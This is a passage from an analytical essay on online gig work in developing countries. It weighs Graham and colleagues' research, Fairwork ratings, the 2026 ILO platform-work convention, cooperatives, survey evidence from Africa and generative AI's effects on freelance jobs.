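The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that being exploited by capitalists is miserable, but not being exploited at all is far worse. Graham and colleagues quote her in a footnote to their conclusion, and several of their interviews support her point. Ellie had gone four years without a job, and Jean had not had a professional job since her teens. Many of the people they interviewed were happy with their work and wages.

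They answer that this comparison leaves out the structure of the market, above all who carries the risk. A client who runs short of money can end a contract the same day. The worker loses the income, while the platform takes its commission on whatever work remains. Ashon, a virtual assistant in Nairobi, fell behind with his rent and had to move to a cheaper area after a long-standing Canadian client changed the terms of his contract.

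Wood and colleagues make a similar argument, drawing on the twentieth-century economic historian Karl Polanyi. He warned against treating labour as a commodity like any other, without laws and customs to protect the people who supply it. Employers have a reason to keep workers healthy if replacing them is expensive, but a client on a platform can replace a sick worker at very little cost. Jayson, a worker in the Philippines, said his online jobs were much like work in an outsourcing office, except that Philippine law protected him in the office.

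The terms of online work are not necessarily acceptable just because people accept them. Ellie was willing to write posts for $2 because she had few choices, and a notice period or a higher minimum rate might have left her better off. Either measure might also have left her with less work, and the study has no evidence on that trade-off.

Graham and colleagues go too far, though, when they suggest that it was odd to expect platforms not to worsen the existing imbalance between workers and employers. They did not compare online workers with similar people in local jobs. Arvin and Tran had left employers who paid them much less, and the pay gap between countries was far smaller online than offline.

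Robinson's point is also a weak defence of the government programmes because it assumes that the choice is between a bad job and no job. About 97 of every 100 visible Nigerian profiles in April 2016 had never earned a dollar, and any of their owners who had bid for work had received no pay for the time they spent on it.

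## The proposed remedies and the evidence since 2018

Graham and colleagues proposed four ways to improve online work in *Digital labour and development*. An outside body could certify decent platforms, workers could organise across borders, governments could regulate the clients in their own countries, and cooperatives could replace the platform companies. By late 2026 the certification idea had become a rating system called Fairwork, and governments had adopted a treaty on platform work, but neither guarantees a freelancer in Nairobi a minimum rate of pay.

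### From fair trade to Fairwork

Certification borrows from fair trade, which gives shoppers a label to look for when they can't visit the farm where their coffee grew. Graham and colleagues thought an organisation could similarly certify that online workers earn a living wage, have some social protection and don't carry an undue share of the risk. They suspected that many clients tolerate bad conditions because they don't know about them. They also saw a practical problem, since tracing a bag of coffee to its growers is much easier than finding everyone whose work went into a page of search results.

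Graham and Jamie Woodcock introduced the plan as the "Fairwork Foundation" in a 2018 paper, which Graham listed in Fairwork's *The Future of Work in the Global South* (2018). The original idea was close to a fair trade label. Mothobi, Schoentgen and Gillwald (2018) wrote in *What is the state of microwork in Africa?* that the foundation would certify platforms' production networks and use consumer pressure. Their institute, Research ICT Africa in Cape Town, was helping to set up the foundation.

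Fairwork scores platforms out of ten, with up to two points for each of five principles (pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation). A platform can get the second point for a principle only if it has the first, and every point requires verifiable evidence. A low score can therefore mean that a platform treats workers badly, or only that there wasn't enough evidence that it treats them well.

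Fairwork first rated online work platforms in 2021, scoring 17 of them using desk research, talks with managers and a survey of 792 workers in 75 countries. In the second round, it scored 15 platforms. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, received the highest score, seven, followed by Jovoto with five and Workana with four.

Fairwork's latest round of ratings, the *Cloudwork Report 2025*, covers 16 platforms, including Upwork, Fiverr, Freelancer and Amazon Mechanical Turk. It reports encouraging improvements but persistent gaps in accountability and worker protections. Platforms may have made some of those improvements for reasons unrelated to Fairwork, so the ratings alone can't show how much difference Fairwork made.

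Platform scores help workers only if someone acts on them. A podcast producer who wants ten hours of interviews transcribed has little reason to check a platform's score first. Platform managers may care more, since a bad score is embarrassing, and they can change the rules for everyone at once. Pay is the hardest part to change on a double auction, where clients and workers set it in thousands of separate bargains. The company would have to set a minimum rate, and some clients might leave.

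### Organising people who never meet

A strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers, but online clients can replace a worker within hours, and most of the workers don't know each other. Graham and colleagues suggested a transnational union, or looser alliances that would campaign on one issue at a time. They also imagined digital picket lines, in which workers could push criticism of a bad employer up the search results, urge others to avoid its jobs, and write to its business partners.

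They doubted that this would be enough. Platforms control the online spaces where much of the protest would take place, and solidarity may depend on people meeting face to face. When a major platform raised its commission in 2016 without consulting anyone, workers in very different parts of the world coordinated their complaints but couldn't mount an effective response.

Drivers are in a better position to organise. Mothobi and colleagues describe how Uber and Taxify drivers gathered in Johannesburg in July 2017 to protest against the 25% Uber took from their fares. India now has a federation of drivers' and delivery riders' groups with more than 30,000 members. Its national adviser, Sangam Tripathy, wrote a critical reading of the 2026 treaty for Labour Review, *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. The workers' organisations Tripathy names are mostly for drivers, domestic workers and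 others with local jobs, which fits the doubts raised in 2017 about whether online workers could organise.

Established unions have achieved more for online workers than those workers have achieved for themselves. The International Trade Union Confederation took part in the treaty negotiations and commissioned a draft text. But the treaty obliges governments to consult only the "most representative" organisations of employers and workers about carrying it out. Labour Review objects that this favours mainstream unions over the newer groups that platform workers have set up.

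### A treaty that follows the worker

Online workers live all over the world, while most of their clients are in a few rich countries. Of the top 20 client countries in the March 2013 project records, only Malaysia (15th) and India (19th) were not high-income. Graham and colleagues therefore proposed that the clients' governments set rules for how clients treat workers anywhere. A Canadian client might owe a Kenyan worker a minimum hourly rate based on the living wage in Kenya, as well as severance pay after a certain period.

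They acknowledged that there was very little political will for this. They also did not discuss a gap in the proposal, which is that if the minimum depends on the worker's country, a client can avoid the Kenyan rate by hiring somewhere cheaper. Ayub, the Kenyan translator, feared clients would do much the same if freelancers in Nairobi held out for more.

Governments took a different approach through the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. At its annual conference in 2025, governments, employers and workers began negotiating a convention on platform work, but agreed on only about 15% of the text. The conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026). De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, had assisted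 the workers' side. Negotiators ran out of time for the accompanying Recommendation, which would give governments more detailed guidance, and postponed it for two or three years.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work, including work by self-employed people for clients abroad. But a government that ratifies it takes on duties towards the platforms operating and the people working in its own territory. The convention has no rules on what a client must pay or how much notice a client must give. So it leaves out the central idea of the 2017 proposal, which was to use the power of the few countries where the clients are. The European Union's directive on platform work also depends on where the worker is, so it protects people working inside the EU but not a Kenyan working for a German client.

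If Kenya ratified the convention, it would have to protect a transcriber in Nairobi who worked for a Canadian through an American platform, but it might struggle to enforce a ruling against a company with no office in Kenya. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that a resolution adopted with the convention stresses cooperation between states for this reason. American help looks doubtful. According to *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, which MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu wrote for an American law firm, the United States voted against the convention and is unlikely to ratify it.

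Lawyers already disagree about which country's law would apply to her. Under Article 19, it should "preferably" be the law of the country where the work is done, "taking into account the contractual arrangements". Labour Review counts this as a loss, because a platform could write another country's law into its terms. De Stefano replies that Article 21 guarantees workers easy access to effective remedies, so a clause that sends a Kenyan to a distant court over a small sum should have no effect. That reading is reasonable, but platforms' lawyers will take advantage of the weak word "preferably".

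The convention does least about pay. Governments must ensure that platform employees get any minimum wage that applies, but they only have to consider doing so for self-employed workers, which is how platforms normally class freelancers. Another article requires governments to judge a worker's employment status mainly by the facts, which might help a driver whose app fixes her fares. It probably would not help most of the freelancers in Graham's study, because they could name a price, look for their own clients and choose their own methods, which makes them look self-employed even if they have little bargaining power.

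It could do more about algorithmic control. A platform would have to tell workers before they join that automated systems affect their access to work, and explain in writing, on request, any significant automated decision that harms that access. In De Stefano's view, a worker who becomes less visible on a platform should learn whether client reviews or slow replies were the cause. The right to a review is narrower and applies when an automated system withholds money, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the working relationship. It does not cover an unfair rating from a client, because a person made that decision.

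The convention may also cover re-outsourcing. Its definition of an intermediary includes those in a subcontracting chain between the platform and the worker, although individuals count only where national law allows. In a country with such a law, the freelancer who offered Dalale a resold job for $3.50 might have had legal responsibilities towards her. Governments would still have to decide what those responsibilities are.

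The convention cannot bind any government before June 2027, because it comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, and it will bind only countries that ratify it. Within a week of the vote, a labour group was urging the Philippines to ratify (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*). In Mauritius, unions took their campaign to the labour minister in September 2026, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

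### Platforms that workers own

The fourth strategy is to run platforms as cooperatives. Platforms don't create the demand for online work, so a cooperative could connect clients who need transcripts with workers who need money just as well as a company could. Graham and colleagues compared this with cooperative supermarkets and building societies, and drew on Trebor Scholz, an early advocate of "platform cooperativism". The members could lower the commission and replace rules that encourage workers to undercut each other, while keeping helpful features such as verified information about skills.

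Graham and colleagues asked what more democratic control would look like, but did not explain how a cooperative would win clients from existing platforms. Investors still own the best-known platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings, such as Upwork and Fiverr. A cooperative would struggle to attract those platforms' best workers, because they can't take their reputation scores with them, and without good workers it would struggle to attract clients.

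The oversupply of workers would also remain. If fifty members apply for one job, forty-nine will not get it, whoever owns the website. Members might share work more fairly, but they would need more clients to have more of it.

### Why the study needed a comparison group

Graham continued the fieldwork in Africa with the geographer Mohammad Amir Anwar. For *The Digital Continent* (2022), they spent five years studying digital work in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda. They spoke to more than 200 people, including online gig workers, call centre staff, union officials and civil servants. They found that digital work gave people income they needed, and gave some of them more freedom, but much of it was insecure and demanding. African workers mostly did the less valuable parts of the work, while firms elsewhere kept control of it.

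The call centre interviews show what another kind of digital job was like in the same countries, but they don't show whether online gig work makes people better off. Arvin's income almost tripled after he left his university in Manila, but a computer science lecturer with his energy might have found a better job in the city anyway, so online work may not account for the whole increase. The Oxford study couldn't separate the effect of online work from what workers would have achieved without it, because it had no comparison group of similar people who did not work online.

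A training programme could create a comparison group quite easily. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places, the organisers can draw lots and compare the earnings of both halves two years later. Because chance decides who gets in, the two halves should be equally talented and determined at the start, so any large difference afterwards probably comes from the programme.

Even such a trial would not show that a programme created jobs. A trained Nigerian might win a transcription contract that would otherwise have gone to an untrained Nigerian. This would count as a success in the trial, although Nigeria as a whole had gained nothing. With such an oversupply of workers, this is a serious possibility. Evaluators would also have to check whether more work was coming into the country.

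### How many people did the work at all

Mothobi and colleagues studied how common online gig work was, which the Oxford team's samples could not show. In 2017 Research ICT Africa surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 9,163 people in Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Tanzania. Only 139 had done what the survey called microwork, or about 2% of the population after weighting.

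Mothobi and colleagues defined microwork much more broadly than usual, including cleaning, driving and shopping jobs that people found through an app. Only 26% of the microworkers, or about 0.5% of the population, did online tasks such as data entry or paid surveys. The researchers put physical work at 53%, but their table gives a total of 37% for driving, shopping and cleaning. The total reaches 53% only if it includes the 16% who answered "other", some of whom may have been freelancing online. Even if everyone outside those three physical jobs worked online, they would make up little more than 1% of the population.

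Lack of internet access explains part of this. In Kenya 27% of people used the internet, and in Rwanda only 9%. Those who did find microwork often depended on it, since only 15% said they could live comfortably without the income. About 30% had sometimes worked without pay. These figures include the cleaners and drivers, so they don't describe online freelancers alone.

The survey is a useful but not fully independent check on the Oxford study. Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for both, and Research ICT Africa was a partner in Fairwork. Still, neither connection gives much reason to doubt the low numbers, which come from a household survey.

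Nigeria had a higher share of microworkers than Kenya (2.7% against 1%) four years after its government launched the Naijacloud programme. This is weak evidence that the programme worked, because Nigeria's figure represents only about 33 people in a sample of 1,200, and most of them may have been doing physical work. Mothobi and colleagues wrote that training schemes of this kind may not have produced the results their backers expected, and that little was known about their effect on jobs or growth. The effect of Malaysia's programme is also hard to judge, because even a full count of participants and their earnings would not show how many would have found other work without it.

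The World Bank's later estimates are far larger. *Working Without Borders* (2023) puts the number of online gig workers worldwide at between 154 million and 435 million. HRreview's article on the 2025 Fairwork ratings, *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*, uses the upper figure. The top of the range is almost three times the bottom, which shows how hard these workers are to count, but even a large workforce is not evidence of development.

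### Generative AI and the jobs in the study

Generative AI can now do much of the writing, data entry and transcription that Graham's team studied, and the first effects appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared posts on a large freelancing platform for writing and coding jobs, which AI could partly automate, with posts for jobs that depended more on manual skills. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for the manual jobs.

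*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked individual freelancers on Upwork. Freelancers in the most exposed writing occupations won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than those in less exposed occupations. These losses are small compared with the fall in job posts, but the study covered established workers, who may have kept existing clients while newcomers found fewer openings.

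A good record did not protect freelancers, and Hui and colleagues found signs that the best of them lost more than others. A long record can help a worker overcome a client's prejudice, but it helps much less when the client no longer wants to hire a person at all. Both studies cover only the first months of ChatGPT, and AI has improved a lot since then, so they are more likely to understate current losses than to exaggerate them.

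AI also creates work, because companies pay people to label data and check a model's answers. Fairwork included data annotation services in its 2025 ratings, and its publications list for 2026 includes an evaluation of a company in the AI supply chain. Some of this work existed earlier, and Kim-Ly used to label images in Vietnam. Its growth doesn't show that it has replaced the lost writing jobs, because a writer in Nairobi may not get the annotation work, and it may pay less or last only until the company no longer needs the data. Researchers would have to follow the same workers from one job to the next to find out whether it has replaced those jobs.

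In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Graham and Callum Cant describe data annotators and content moderators in East Africa. They take the questions about bargaining power and hidden supply chains from the earlier research and apply them to the companies that build AI.
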